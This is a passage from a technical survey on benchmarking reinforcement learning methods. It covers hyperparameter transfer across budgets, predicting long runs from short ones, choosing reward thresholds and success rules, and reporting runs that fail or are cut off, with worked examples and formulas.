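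To measure whether a hyperparameter needs retuning, they ranked its values at each budget and measured how far each value moved. Suppose a hyperparameter has three values that rank first, second and third in short runs, and third, second and first in long ones. The values move by 2, 0 and 2 places. Dividing each move by 2, the largest possible, gives 1, 0 and 1, and the average, 0.67, is the score. A score of 0 means the ranking stayed the same, so the researcher can keep the old setting. Values whose results overlap share a rank, so that small random differences don't count as moves.

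They found that the best settings for 100,000 steps mostly did not carry over to 40 million frames. The setting with the most surprising effect was Adam's epsilon, a tiny constant used mainly to prevent division by numbers close to zero. For DER, the order of epsilon's best values switched between the two budgets. The other setting most in need of retuning was the update period, the number of steps between updates to the network. This fits how researchers had already tuned it by hand. Rainbow, designed for 200 million frames, updates its network every 4 steps, while DER updates after every step to learn more from limited experience.

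The long runs took one to two days each, compared with two to four hours for the short ones, so at 40 million frames Obando-Ceron and colleagues tested only the values they judged most informative. This may have made the differences look somewhat larger than a random choice would have. Still, the finding is a problem for anyone who extends a short comparison by running it longer with the same settings. A method that falls behind in the longer run may have reached its limit or may just need new settings, and finding out which requires retuning both methods at the new budget.

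In the same study, settings carried over fairly well from one agent to the other but poorly between budgets, which is a reason for caution about comparisons at a single budget. They carried over even worse between games, and in some pairs of games the ranking of batch sizes was completely reversed.

Retuning may take less computation if the best settings change predictably with the budget. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the best model size, batch size and learning rate follow power laws in the amount of training computation. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in computation multiplies the best value by the same factor. A researcher could then find the best batch size at a few small budgets and use those results to calculate it for a large one, whereas reusing a small-budget value would probably fail.

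### Ahead per step, behind per hour

Measuring the budget in hours instead of steps can also reverse a ranking, even when the runs are the same. Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, trained PPO, SAC and TD-MPC2 on 18 simulated control tasks with six seeds each. TD-MPC2 is a model-based method that plans its actions with a learned model. They focused on policies trained in a simulator and then used elsewhere, a setting where the engineer's time is scarcer than simulated steps.

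SAC and TD-MPC2 were generally ahead of PPO after the same number of steps, but PPO often reached a good score in fewer hours. In the same set of training runs on finger-spin, in which a simulated finger spins an object, SAC and TD-MPC2 clearly needed fewer steps than PPO but clearly more time.

The reversal comes entirely from differences in speed. Hamed and colleagues converted steps into hours using each method's average time per step, measured during a representative part of training. Each method's curve over time is therefore its curve over steps with the horizontal axis rescaled by a constant. If PPO completes steps 50 times as fast as SAC, it reaches a given score sooner whenever it needs fewer than 50 times as many steps.

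PPO was fast largely because it collected experience from 2,048 copies of the environment at once, while SAC and TD-MPC2 each used one. These are the usual configurations, and Hamed and colleagues say that their result applies to the methods as people commonly run them. This is the relevant comparison for an engineer who wants to train a policy quickly with existing software. It doesn't show that PPO is inherently faster, because the number of copies differs along with the method. SAC can use many copies too, as it did on CRAX, where it took only about three times as long as PPO for the same number of steps. Better sample efficiency could easily outweigh that difference. The three methods also came from separate codebases, so some of the difference in speed may be due to implementation.

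The graphs also differ in their dark curves, which show the best of the six runs in the graphs over time and the mean of all six in the graphs over steps. Comparing the dark curves therefore mixes this difference with the change from steps to time, and showing the best of six runs makes a method whose results vary a lot look better than it usually is. The graphs over time also include all six runs as lighter curves, which are safer to rely on. Plotting the mean in both would have isolated the effect of the time scale.

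### Can short runs predict the winner of long ones?

Crossing curves would matter less if researchers could predict when they will cross. Such predictions have become urgent for large language models, which companies now train with reinforcement learning to solve mathematics and programming problems. A single run can take tens of thousands of GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), so comparing many methods at full length is impractical.

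Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to find out whether the early part of a run predicts the rest. Their models learned to solve mathematics problems, with a reward for each correct answer. Every 100 training steps they measured the pass rate, the share of correct answers, on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the results:

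$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{R_\infty - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{s}}$$

Here $C$ is the computation used so far, $R_0$ the pass rate at the start, and $R_\infty$ the ceiling the curve approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computation at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and $s$ sets how steeply the curve rises. Two methods can differ in their ceilings, how fast they approach them, or both. If the faster method has the lower ceiling, the curves cross.

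This happened with batch size, the number of answers the model learns from in each update. For a batch of 768, the fitted ceiling was 0.610 and the halfway point came at 2,542 GPU-hours. For a batch of 2,048, the ceiling was 0.645 but the halfway point came only at 10,909. If both runs start from a pass rate of 0.3, a value assumed here for illustration, the fitted curves give these pass rates:

| GPU-hours | 4,000 | 16,000 | 38,000 | 100,000 |
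|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch of 768 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Batch of 2,048 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.64 |

A team that stopped at 16,000 GPU-hours and picked the leader would choose the smaller batch, which performs worse in the long run. Raising the limit on answer length from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens (the word fragments a model writes in) similarly slowed early progress but led to a higher performance ceiling.

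Picking the early leader is therefore unreliable, and Khatri and colleagues compare the fitted ceilings instead. To test the predictions, they fitted curves to the first 8,000 GPU-hours of many runs and continued the runs to 16,000. In their largest experiment, they fitted the first 50,000 GPU-hours and continued to 100,000. The later results closely followed the predictions both times. Three repetitions of one recipe gave ceilings within 0.015 of one another, so the researchers treat differences below 0.02 as noise.

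Many methods differ by less than that margin. Removing the components of the ScaleRL recipe one at a time left nearly every version with about the same performance ceiling, and the versions differed mainly in how fast they reached it. The forecasts could separate good recipes from clearly worse ones, but they could not rank the good ones by final performance.

Fitted curves also failed to predict the results of unstable methods. Khatri and colleagues compared ScaleRL with four published recipes. One, based on a method called GRPO, broke down after about 6,000 GPU-hours, when too many of the model's answers exceeded the length limit and were cut off. A smooth curve fitted to such a run before the collapse does not predict it. The share of cut-off answers was a better warning. In their experiments with a batch size of 768, training usually became unstable when that share reached 10 to 15%.

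The forecasts also depend heavily on the type of curve. For the 100,000-hour run, an S-shaped curve fitted to the results between 1,500 and 50,000 hours gave a ceiling of 0.645, close to where the run flattened out. A power law fitted to the same data gave a ceiling of 1.0, a perfect score. Leaving out the results before 5,000 hours lowered the power law's estimate to 0.74.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, had the same difficulty with two curves that both fitted well. They trained a model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network) on mathematics problems, and a second copy on mathematics and programming. They fitted the S-shaped curve and a log-linear curve to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the computation. A log-linear curve rises by the same amount every time computation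 doubles and never levels off.

Over the first 200 steps, the two curves were often nearly identical. After that, the mathematics run followed the log-linear curve more closely, while the mixed run levelled off and on average followed the S-shaped one. Predicting a crossing requires knowing which run will flatten, and the early results could not show this. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics tests and average scores but much less reliable for programming and planning tests, even though the second model had trained on some programming problems. Khatri and colleagues had an easier prediction task because they fitted their curves to problems of the same kind as the training problems.

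Short runs have only partly predicted the ranking of long ones. Fitted curves worked well for stable methods on problems close to the training data, when the long run used about twice as much computation as the short one. Nobody in these studies predicted a winner at 100 times the budget, the ratio between the two Atari budgets that Obando-Ceron and colleagues compared. A forecast that needs the first half of a run saves at most half of the run's computation.

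Researchers can also save computation by comparing methods on a small model and using the winner on a large one. This changes model size rather than training length, but the risk is similar. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared methods for the last stage of language-model training at four model sizes, using a test of school mathematics. Among five methods tested at every size, SimPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, ranked last with 1.5 billion parameters and first with 7 billion. Plain imitation of correct solutions went from first to last.

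Much of the reversal may be due to formatting, because the test counted only answers in the required format. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO scored 85.8% and imitation 76.4%. A looser rule for finding the answer in the text would lower SimPO to about 80.9% and raise imitation to about 80.3%. Li also tested only one family of models. A reinforcement learning method did best at 1.5 billion parameters, with 58.0%, but Li did not run these methods on the two larger sizes, so its rank there is unknown.

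## How is a reward threshold set, and when has a run reached it?

Researchers can compare methods by time to threshold instead of at a fixed budget. The result then depends on which score they choose as the threshold and what counts as reaching it, because learning curves are noisy and level off at different heights.

### Where thresholds come from

Many standard tasks come with a threshold. In *OpenAI Gym*, Brockman, Cheung and colleagues (2016) introduced a toolkit of common tasks for researchers. They suggested measuring learning speed by the number of episodes needed to reach a threshold, and acknowledged that the threshold for each task is chosen "in an ad-hoc way".

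The best-known example is CartPole, a pole-balancing task in which the agent earns one point for every step. Version 0 ends episodes at 200 steps and version 1 at 500, so these are the highest possible returns. For Gymnasium, the successor to Gym, the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* page lists thresholds of 195 and 475. An older version of the page listed 200 and 500, which only a perfect agent can reach. An agent that averages 480 on version 1 therefore meets the current threshold but not the older one.

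The averaging window matters as much as the threshold. In Gym, solving version 0 of CartPole meant averaging 195 over 100 consecutive episodes, but the current page gives no window. An agent that reaches 475 once may have been lucky, so a paper that reports CartPole as "solved" has to state how many episodes it averaged. The Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander* page also gives no averaging window. It lists a threshold of 200 and counts a single episode as a solution if it scores at least 200, a rule that goes back to the original *Lunar Lander* code in Gym. Under this rule, an agent that alternates between scores of 250 and 100 solves every other episode but averages only 175.

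Researchers also commonly base the threshold on human performance. On Atari, a normalised score of 1 is the average that professional game testers reached after about two hours of practice. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, notes that human world records have a median normalised score of 44. A "human-level" threshold therefore depends heavily on which humans the researcher chooses for comparison.

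A threshold can also be a fraction of the best possible performance. In *An Optimization Framework for Task Sequencing in Curriculum Learning*, Foglino, Christakou and Leonetti (2019) allow the threshold to be the value of the optimal policy when that is known. When it isn't, the threshold can be based on a very good agent instead. Brockman and colleagues give the example of 90% of the maximum performance of a heavily trained agent. This threshold rises whenever someone trains a better agent. It is also too high when returns are negative, because 90% of a best score of −100 is −90, which is better than the best agent. Measuring the percentage from the score of random play instead of from zero avoids this problem.

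The threshold can also be the final score of an older method. Dorner used DQN's median Atari score to measure how much less experience newer methods needed to match it. Such a threshold has a clear meaning, but it is easy to reach if the older method is weak.

Whatever its source, a threshold is more trustworthy if the researcher chose it before seeing the results. Suppose the threshold in the invented example is a score of 80. A's three successful runs level off at 85, while all of B's runs reach 90 about 150 episodes after reaching 80.

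| Threshold | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 3 of 5 runs, after 250 episodes on average | 5 of 5 runs, after 700 episodes on average |
| 90 | 0 of 5 runs | 5 of 5 runs, after 850 episodes on average |

A looks almost three times as fast with a threshold of 80, on the seeds where it works, but counts as never learning the task with a threshold of 90. Both thresholds look natural, so a researcher who had already seen the curves could pick either one without reporting anything false. On Khatri and colleagues' fitted curves, the smaller batch likewise reaches a pass rate of 0.52 about four times as fast as the larger one but never reaches 0.62.

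### Rules for success

Under the simplest rule, first crossing, a run has reached the threshold as soon as its score does. The formula for time to threshold uses this rule. Because scores fluctuate, one lucky checkpoint can satisfy it. To require more evidence, researchers can average the score over a window or require $k$ successes in the last $n$ attempts. A rule of sustained performance requires the score to reach the threshold and stay there, either for a set number of checkpoints or until the end of the run.

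Suppose a researcher tests one agent every 100 episodes and gets scores of 60, 82, 70, 78, 85, 88, 79, 86, 90 and 91. With a threshold of 80, the rules give these times:

| Rule | Time to threshold (episodes) |
|---|---|
| First score of at least 80 | 200 |
| Average of the last three scores at least 80 | 600 |
| Four of the last five scores at least 80 | 900 |
| Every score at least 80 from then until the end of the run | 800 |

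The time to threshold for this run ranges from 200 to 900 episodes, depending on the rule. The last rule can't serve as a stopping criterion, because the researcher only learns at the end of the run that the agent met it at episode 800. It also becomes stricter as the budget grows, since a longer run gives the score more time to dip below the threshold.

Averaging over a window causes a delay that can obscure differences between methods. If an agent on CartPole-v0 jumps from a return of 20 to a perfect 200 and stays there, its average over 100 episodes takes another 98 episodes to reach the threshold of 195. A method that makes this jump after 50 episodes would therefore reach the threshold at episode 148, and one that takes 100 episodes would reach it at 198, so the first method would appear only a third faster even though it learns twice as fast.

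Scores collected during training are also affected by exploration, which may include bad actions, and by changes to the policy within the window. Foglino and colleagues therefore pause training at regular intervals and run the current policy for several episodes without exploration or learning. A run reaches the threshold when its average return in one of these evaluations is high enough. Their method is designed for curricula, so the time to threshold includes every action taken in the easier practice tasks. They also point out that two agents can reach a threshold at the same time even if one collected much more reward on the way.

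Sefrin, Radons and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum reinforcement learning in dynamic environments*, ran the same comparison with two stopping criteria. They simulated agents in a small grid, where the agent had seven moves to catch a moving target. One was an ordinary, classical agent. The other was a hybrid that used a quantum search routine to find successful sequences of moves sooner. In one experiment, training stopped when four of the last five attempts had succeeded. In the other, it lasted 250 episodes. The first experiment gave these averages over 1,000 runs per agent:

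| Episodes needed for | Classical agent | Hybrid agent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| First success | 58.4 | 17.9 | 3.3 |
| A 20% chance of success | 84.6 | 33.8 | 2.5 |
| Four successes in five attempts | 94.2 | 44.5 | 2.1 |

The hybrid agent's advantage shrinks from 3.3 times to 2.1 times as the required success rate rises. Its lead in episodes hardly changes after the 20% mark, because it gains most of that lead early, while successes are still rare. When both agents train for a fixed number of episodes, the gap between their success rates depends on that number. After 100 episodes, the hybrid agent succeeded 99.3% of the time and the classical agent 69.3%. By 250 episodes, the classical agent had reached 97.9%, so comparing only final performance would have shown almost no difference.

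In another pair of experiments, the target switched to a new path partway through training. In one, the switch came when an agent met the four-in-five stopping criterion, so the agents had learned the old path about equally well by then. In the other, it came after a fixed 100 episodes, so the faster learner had learned the old path more strongly and had more to unlearn. At one setting, the hybrid agent's chance of success just after the fixed switch was about a tenth of the classical agent's, but the hybrid agent overtook the classical agent roughly 60 episodes later.

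### False successes

An agent can easily meet a four-in-five rule by luck. If it succeeds half the time, it has a 19% chance of meeting the rule in any five attempts. Luck can also satisfy a rule that requires nine successes in the last ten attempts if the researcher applies it many times, even though that rule sounds much stricter.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 70% of episodes and isn't improving. The probability that it succeeds at least nine times in ten episodes is

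$$10 \times 0.7^9 \times 0.3 + 0.7^{10} \approx 0.149$$

The first term is the probability of exactly nine successes and the second the probability of ten. If the researcher checks 20 independent windows, meaning 20 separate blocks of ten episodes, the probability that the agent passes at least once is

$$1 - (1 - 0.149)^{20} \approx 0.96$$

The researcher will almost certainly declare that the agent has learned the task, although its true success rate is well below 90%.

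Researchers usually check after every episode instead, so neighbouring windows share nine of their ten episodes and tend to give the same result. The formula for independent windows then overstates the risk. For example, 20 episodes contain 11 overlapping windows. The formula gives a probability of 0.83 that the agent passes at least one, but the true probability is 0.42.

However, for a given amount of training, checking after every episode makes a false success at least as likely as checking separate blocks does. If the same 20 episodes were checked as two separate blocks of 10, the probability of a false success would be only 0.28. Over 200 episodes, the 191 overlapping windows include all 20 separate blocks, so the probability is at least 0.96.

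This error also favours methods that improve slowly. Such a method spends more episodes at a success rate of 70% than one that improves quickly, so it has more chances to pass before its true success rate is high enough, and it may look faster than it is.

Fresh evaluation episodes greatly reduce the problem. When an agent passes a window, the researcher can pause training and test the policy on 100 new episodes, requiring at least 90 successes. The lucky episodes that triggered the test don't count towards it, and an agent with a true success rate of 70% passes less than twice in a million tests. But an agent with a true success rate of 90% fails about 42% of the time, so the researcher may want to set the pass mark slightly below the success rate of interest. Tests with fewer episodes are less reliable, especially if an agent that fails can resume training and retake the test, because each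 attempt is another chance to pass by luck.

Chance also affects whether a run reaches the threshold. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider et al., 2025) reports on AlgoPerf, a competition that measured how quickly algorithms for training neural networks reached a target on each of several tasks. Each algorithm was run five times per task and scored by its median time, so at least three runs had to reach the target within the time limit. On one image-recognition task, only one algorithm managed this. Three others reached the target at least once and fell just short in their other runs. When several methods level off close to the threshold, small random differences can determine which of them succeed.

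### Measuring progress at a fixed score

Dorner used thresholds to measure how fast the field's sample efficiency improved up to 2020. For a set of Atari games and simulated robot tasks, Dorner collected published learning curves, read off the number of samples at which each curve first reached a given score, and tracked the lowest number over time. Dorner acknowledges that using the first time a curve reaches the score introduces some bias and noise, because training scores fluctuate.

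Sample efficiency improved at every score threshold, but the rate varied with the threshold. The number of samples needed to match DQN's median Atari score halved about every 11 months. For the higher score of C51, a later method, halving took 18 months. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, it took 24 months at a score of 1,000 but 8 months at 3,000. At C51's level, the record changed only once in three years, and Dorner's four ways of fitting a trend gave halving times between 1.2 and 42.6 months.

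A method that never reached a level has no sample count at that level, so it could not set a record. Dorner took the current record at each paper's publication date, starting after the first success at that level, so a failure can appear only as a date on which the record stayed the same. Dorner also left out one paper, partly because its results were far below the thresholds. These choices are reasonable in a study of the best methods, but the trend doesn't show how reliably a typical method reached each level.

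Some very fast methods are also missing. Dorner excluded a result if the published plot started above the score in question or was too coarse near zero samples, because the plot then didn't show how many samples the method needed to reach that score. Some of these methods might have set new records, so progress on those tasks may have been faster than the estimates suggest.

### Using more than one threshold

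Results reported at several thresholds depend less on the choice of any one. This requires no extra training, because a single run gives a time for every threshold it passes. Hansen and colleagues, who test numerical optimisers, plot the share of all targets that a method has reached within each budget. In one example they use 51 targets per function, at distances from the optimum ranging from 100 down to 0.00000001. Targets that a method never reaches still count in the total, so that method's curve levels off below 100%.

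In the invented example, thresholds of 80 and 90 give ten combinations of run and threshold for each method. After 500 episodes, A has met the threshold in three of the ten and B in none. After 1,000 episodes, A still has three and B has all ten. Readers can see both A's early lead and its failures without relying on a single threshold, but the result still depends on which set of thresholds the researcher chooses. If most of them are easy, the curve mainly measures early learning.

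COCO, the benchmarking platform that Hansen and colleagues describe, can also derive targets from a reference method. The researcher chooses several budgets and looks up how long the reference method took, on average, to reach various scores. The target for each budget is the easiest score that took the reference method longer than that budget. Suppose it reached scores of 50, 60, 70 and 80 after 150, 240, 420 and 700 episodes. A budget of 200 episodes then gives a target of 60, and a budget of 500 gives a target of 80. A new method that reaches 60 within 200 episodes is faster than the reference method, which took 240.

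This is a good way to set thresholds on an unfamiliar task, since a sensible number of episodes is easier to pick than a sensible score. Hansen and colleagues count it as a disadvantage that the targets depend on the reference data. COCO's reference is an artificial optimiser that combines entries from a 2009 workshop, using whichever was fastest on average for each problem and target. It is two to three times as fast as the best results of any single entry.

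The best recent evidence on how much rankings can change when the targets move comes from neural network training in general rather than reinforcement learning. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 entries on nine AlgoPerf tasks, including speech recognition, translation and language modelling. Each entry had to use the same settings on every task, apart from the batch size.

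Each entry's score is based on how its times compare with the fastest entry's. A curve shows the share of tasks on which the entry reached the target within a given factor of the fastest time, such as 1.5 times, for a range of factors. The score is the area under this curve, scaled so that an entry that is fastest on every task scores 1. An entry that misses a target gets an infinite time for that task, which adds nothing to its score.

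To see how much near misses mattered, Kasimbeg and colleagues recalculated the ranking with targets 10% easier. They also rescored the original results by number of training steps instead of time. PyTorch and JAX, in the table, are software frameworks.

| Entry | Original rank | Rank with easier targets | Rank by steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule-Free AdamW v2 (PyTorch) | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| AdEMAMix, with settings that make it equivalent to AdamW | 2 | 7 | 2 |
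| Schedule-Free AdamW v2 (JAX) | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Muon (PyTorch) | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| AdEMAMix | 12 | 2 | 11 |
| Single-worker DiLoCo | 13 | 13 | 13 |

The easier targets moved AdEMAMix from twelfth place to second. It had reached only three of the nine original targets but reached seven of the easier ones. The entry equivalent to AdamW barely changed its score but fell from second place to seventh because others overtook it. With targets 12% easier, Muon came first. On one image-recognition task, six entries reached the easier target. No entry had reached the original target in time, so that task did not help rank them.

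The same percentage can be generous on one task and strict on another. With the easier targets, the NAdamW baseline needed only about 5% of its original time on click prediction, but about 75% on language modelling. Part of the change in rankings therefore reflects which tasks became easy. Still, the results are a strong reason not to treat a ranking at one set of targets as final.

Counting steps instead of time had much less effect, and no entry moved by more than one place. However, an entry that missed a target within the time limit still counted as a failure, even if it would have needed few steps. The step-based ranking therefore can't fully reflect the strengths of entries with slow but effective steps, which are most likely to benefit from the change. The entries also used different batch sizes, so equal numbers of steps don't mean equal amounts of data.

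### Requiring reward and safety together

A reward threshold alone can declare a dangerous agent successful. A joint threshold requires adequate reward and an acceptable level of safety at the same checkpoint:

$$T_{\tau,d} = \min\{\, t_k : m_k \ge \tau \text{ and } c_k \le d \,\}$$

This is the formula for time to threshold with the cost limit $d$ added, where $c_k$ is the average cost per episode at checkpoint $k$. If the cost is 1 for every unsafe event and 0 otherwise, $c_k$ is the average number of violations per episode. Tomilin and colleagues use a similar idea to rank finished policies on CRAX.

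The joint time to threshold is the first time a run meets the reward and safety conditions together, and it can't be worked out from the times at which each is first met separately. For example, a robot that still barely moves after 100 episodes may meet the safety condition. It might then reach the reward threshold after 300 episodes by driving recklessly, and learn to drive both well and safely only after 800. Its joint time to threshold is 800 episodes, although it had met each condition separately by episode 300.

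In the invented example, A has 0.2 violations per episode and B has 0.1, where each unsafe event is one violation. With a limit of 0.25, both are safe enough and their times to threshold don't change. With a limit of 0.15, A fails on every seed and B still succeeds on all five. The safety limit can therefore decide the comparison, as the reward threshold can, so the researcher should fix both in advance.

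Luck also affects whether an agent appears to meet the safety requirement. Suppose no episode has more than one violation. In a test of ten episodes, A stays within the limit of 0.15 violations per episode if it has at most one violation, which happens 38% of the time. With 100 episodes, its chance of staying within the limit falls to 13%. Tests must be far longer when the limit is very low. If the limit is one violation per 1,000 episodes, an agent with ten times that rate still has a 37% chance of having none in 100 episodes.

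## How should runs that never reach the threshold be reported?

In the invented example, the researcher stopped two of method A's five runs at the cap of 1,000 episodes, so A's results are 200, 250, 300, more than 1,000 and more than 1,000. Averaging them requires a decision about how to treat the two stopped runs. Common choices give A averages from 250 to 4,150 episodes, while B's average stays at 700.

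### Slow runs and collapsed runs

A censored run may only be slow. If one of A's failed runs was improving steadily, it might have reached the threshold at episode 1,100 had the researcher kept training it. Or the run may have collapsed, in which case it would never reach the threshold, however long it trained. If a method sometimes collapses this way, its true average time to threshold is infinite.

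A rising learning curve suggests that a run is slow, while a long flat stretch suggests that it has collapsed. Inspecting the network sometimes gives better evidence. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, tried a machine-discovered learning rule on the Atari game Pong. None of the 30 runs improved on its starting policy by even two points. In a check at 1 million steps, the first layer of the network produced only zeros for all 18 test observations. An agent in that state can't tell one screen from another, so a longer run probably wouldn't have helped.

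Most papers don't have such evidence, and a curve that has been flat for 700 episodes can still jump. Hansen and colleagues suggest running the algorithm longer as one remedy for missing times. This gives a measured time for slow runs, but for collapsed runs it only raises the lower bound.

### Six summaries of the same ten runs

The table shows six ways to summarise the invented example with a cap of 1,000 episodes.

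| Treatment of failed runs | Method A | Method B | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 250 | 700 | How long does a run take, if it succeeds? |
| Enter the cap | 550 | 700 | How many episodes does a run use before it succeeds or hits the cap? |
| Enter ten times the cap (PAR10) | 4,150 | 700 | How long does a run take, if a failure costs as much as 10,000 episodes? |
| Count them as infinite and take the median | 300 | 700 | By when have half the runs succeeded? |
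| Report the success rate | 60% | 100% | How often does a run succeed within 1,000 episodes? |
| Restart until a run succeeds | 917 | 700 | How many episodes does it take, on average, to get one successful agent? |

A wins three of these comparisons and B wins the other three.

Dropping the failures is the most misleading option unless the success rate appears next to the average. Suppose A's fourth run had succeeded at episode 990 instead of failing. A would be a better method, but its average would rise from 250 to 435. In *Run2Survive*, Tornede, Wever and colleagues (2020) discuss the same issue in algorithm selection, where a program predicts which solver will be fastest on a given problem. More than 70% of the runtimes in some of their datasets are censored, and they warn that a model trained only on the completed runs can be far too optimistic.

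Entering the cap for failed runs gives A an average of (200 + 250 + 300 + 1,000 + 1,000) / 5 = 550. As Tornede and colleagues point out, this systematically underestimates the true times, because every failed run needed more than the cap. But 550 is the exact average amount of training used per run, if each run ended on success or at the cap.

PAR10, a standard score in algorithm selection, counts each failure as ten times the cap. A's five entries add up to 20,750, of which 20,000 is penalty. The factor of ten is a convention, and in this example any factor above 1.375 puts B ahead. A penalty makes sense when the harm from a failure is known, as with a missed deadline, and the researcher can set the factor to match it. AlgoPerf is stricter and gives no credit for a missed target.

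The median doesn't require assigning a number to failed runs, as long as more than half the runs succeed. If one more of A's runs had failed, A's median would have gone from 300 to infinity. *Benchmarking Quantum Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a more general measure, the number of interactions a method needs to reach a performance threshold with a chosen probability. In the invented example, A needs 300 episodes for a probability of 60% and B needs 700. For 80%, B needs 750 and A never reaches that probability. The paper counts one algorithm as outperforming another if it needs significantly fewer samples at some threshold and probability. Leaving significance aside, A and B would each outperform the other, so the probability has to be fixed in advance.

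Success rates don't measure speed, and they are very uncertain with few seeds. If A and B were equally reliable and two of the ten runs failed, both failures would fall on the same method 44% of the time. B's 100% success rate against A's 60% in the example is therefore weak evidence that B is more reliable.

### Moving the cap

Most of these numbers also depend on the cap. Each cell in the next table lists A's result first, and the last column assumes that A's two failed runs still haven't succeeded after 2,000 episodes.

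| A / B | Cap of 500 | Cap of 1,000 | Cap of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 3 / 0 | 3 / 5 | 3 / 5 |
| Mean of successful runs | 250 / none | 250 / 700 | 250 / 700 |
| Mean with the cap entered | 350 / 500 | 550 / 700 | 950 / 700 |
| PAR10 | 2,150 / 5,000 | 4,150 / 700 | 8,150 / 700 |
| Median | 300 / not reached | 300 / 700 | 300 / 700 |
| Average with restarts | 583 / undefined | 917 / 700 | 1,583 / 700 |

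With a cap of 500, B never succeeds, so its mean of 500 is just the cap. Reporting that A is 1.4 times as fast as B would compare A with a number the researcher picked. *Sampling and Curvature in First-Exit Comparisons for Momentum SGD* (2026), a study of a common training algorithm for neural networks, includes the same caveat about its own results. When every run in a group is censored, a ratio to that group is a comparison with the length of the observation window, not with an observed time.

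With a cap of 2,000 episodes, B overtakes A on the mean when failed runs are entered at the cap. The order switches at a cap of 1,375, even though the runs themselves don't change, because the two failed runs add more to the mean as the cap rises. This effect can be large. *OSCAR* (2026) tests robots that learn how long to wait for an obstacle to move, and its average counts any episode in which the robot doesn't reach its goal as taking the full timeout of 3,600 seconds. The paper attributes one baseline's poor average to that large timeout.

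The median is the most stable of these measures, because a higher cap can't change it once more than half the runs have succeeded. Using different caps for different methods also limits the comparison. Hansen and colleagues note that algorithms are comparable only up to the smallest budget given to any of them, so if A had a cap of 1,000 episodes and B a cap of 500, only the first 500 episodes of A's runs could be compared with B's.

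### The cost of trying again

Hansen and colleagues credit the average with restarts to a 1997 paper by Price and use it in COCO to compare numerical optimisers. In reinforcement learning, this average applies to someone who needs one successful agent and starts again with a new seed whenever a run fails.

Let $p$ be the probability that a run succeeds, $\bar t_s$ the average length of a successful run, and $\bar t_f$ the average length of a failed one. Write $E$ for the expected total number of episodes. With probability $p$, the first attempt succeeds and takes $\bar t_s$ on average. Otherwise the user loses $\bar t_f$ episodes and is back at the start, with an expected $E$ still to go:

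$$E = p\,\bar t_s + (1-p)(\bar t_f + E)$$

Solving for $E$ gives

$$E = \bar t_s + \frac{1-p}{p}\,\bar t_f$$

The fraction is the average number of failures before the first success. For A it is 0.4 / 0.6, or two thirds, so

$$E = 250 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 1{,}000 \approx 917$$

When $p$ is the observed share of successful runs, the formula reduces to the total episodes across all runs divided by the number of successful runs, which for A is 2,750 / 3.

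This measure combines speed and reliability without an arbitrary penalty, which is an advantage over PAR10. It is still an average, and for A no single outcome is close to it. COCO also simulates the restarts by drawing recorded runs at random until one is successful and adding their lengths. For A, the total is 200 to 300 episodes 60% of the time and at least 1,200 otherwise.

The result depends heavily on when failed runs stop. Hansen and colleagues consider the stopping rule part of the algorithm, and note that ending stagnating runs in good time can improve its performance. If the user of A gives up on every run after 300 episodes, the same three seeds succeed and the average is

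$$\frac{200 + 250 + 300 + 300 + 300}{3} = 450$$

This is well below B's 700. A user who gives up on runs early should therefore prefer A, while one who waits 1,000 episodes before giving up should prefer B. The restart point of 300 was chosen in hindsight, so a researcher who wants to report the 450 should choose the restart point on one set of seeds and test it on another. Restarting must also be acceptable in practice, which is less clear when abandoned runs also cause accidents.

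Hansen and colleagues describe several limits. Without a single success, the average is undefined, as for B with a cap of 500. It can also be far too pessimistic if the researcher imposed the cap for the sake of the benchmark and fewer than half the runs succeed. With a cap of 650 episodes, B succeeds on two of five seeds, and its average is

$$\frac{600 + 650 + 3 \times 650}{2} = 1{,}600$$

B's true average is 700. The calculation assumes that the user abandons three runs that needed only 50 to 150 more episodes, but no one familiar with B would abandon them.

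When few runs succeed, methods can also appear to differ greatly when the difference may be due to chance. If one method succeeds in 4 of 15 runs and another in none of 15, only the first has an average, which looks decisive. Hansen and colleagues point out that the difference is not significant at the 5% level. If both methods were equally good, all four successes would fall to the same method about 10% of the time.

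### Kaplan–Meier curves

Medical researchers have long faced the same problem, because studies often end while some patients are still alive. Their standard tool, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, uses each patient's data for as long as the study followed that patient. For training runs, it estimates the survival function $S(t)$, the probability that a run is still below the threshold after $t$ episodes. "Survival" is an odd word for failing to learn, but the mathematics is the same. Krüger, Lorenz and Wörz (2022), in *Too much information*, apply it to programs that solve logic problems, with the formula

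$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{i:\,t_i \le t} \left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Each $t_i$ is a time at which at least one run succeeds, $d_i$ is the number of runs that succeed at $t_i$, and $n_i$ is the number still running and unsuccessful just before $t_i$.

For A, all five runs are still going when one succeeds at episode 200, so the curve drops to 4/5 = 0.8. At episode 250, one of the remaining four succeeds, and the curve drops to 0.8 × 3/4 = 0.6. At episode 300, one of the remaining three succeeds, and the curve drops to 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4. It then stays flat until the cap, after which there are no data.

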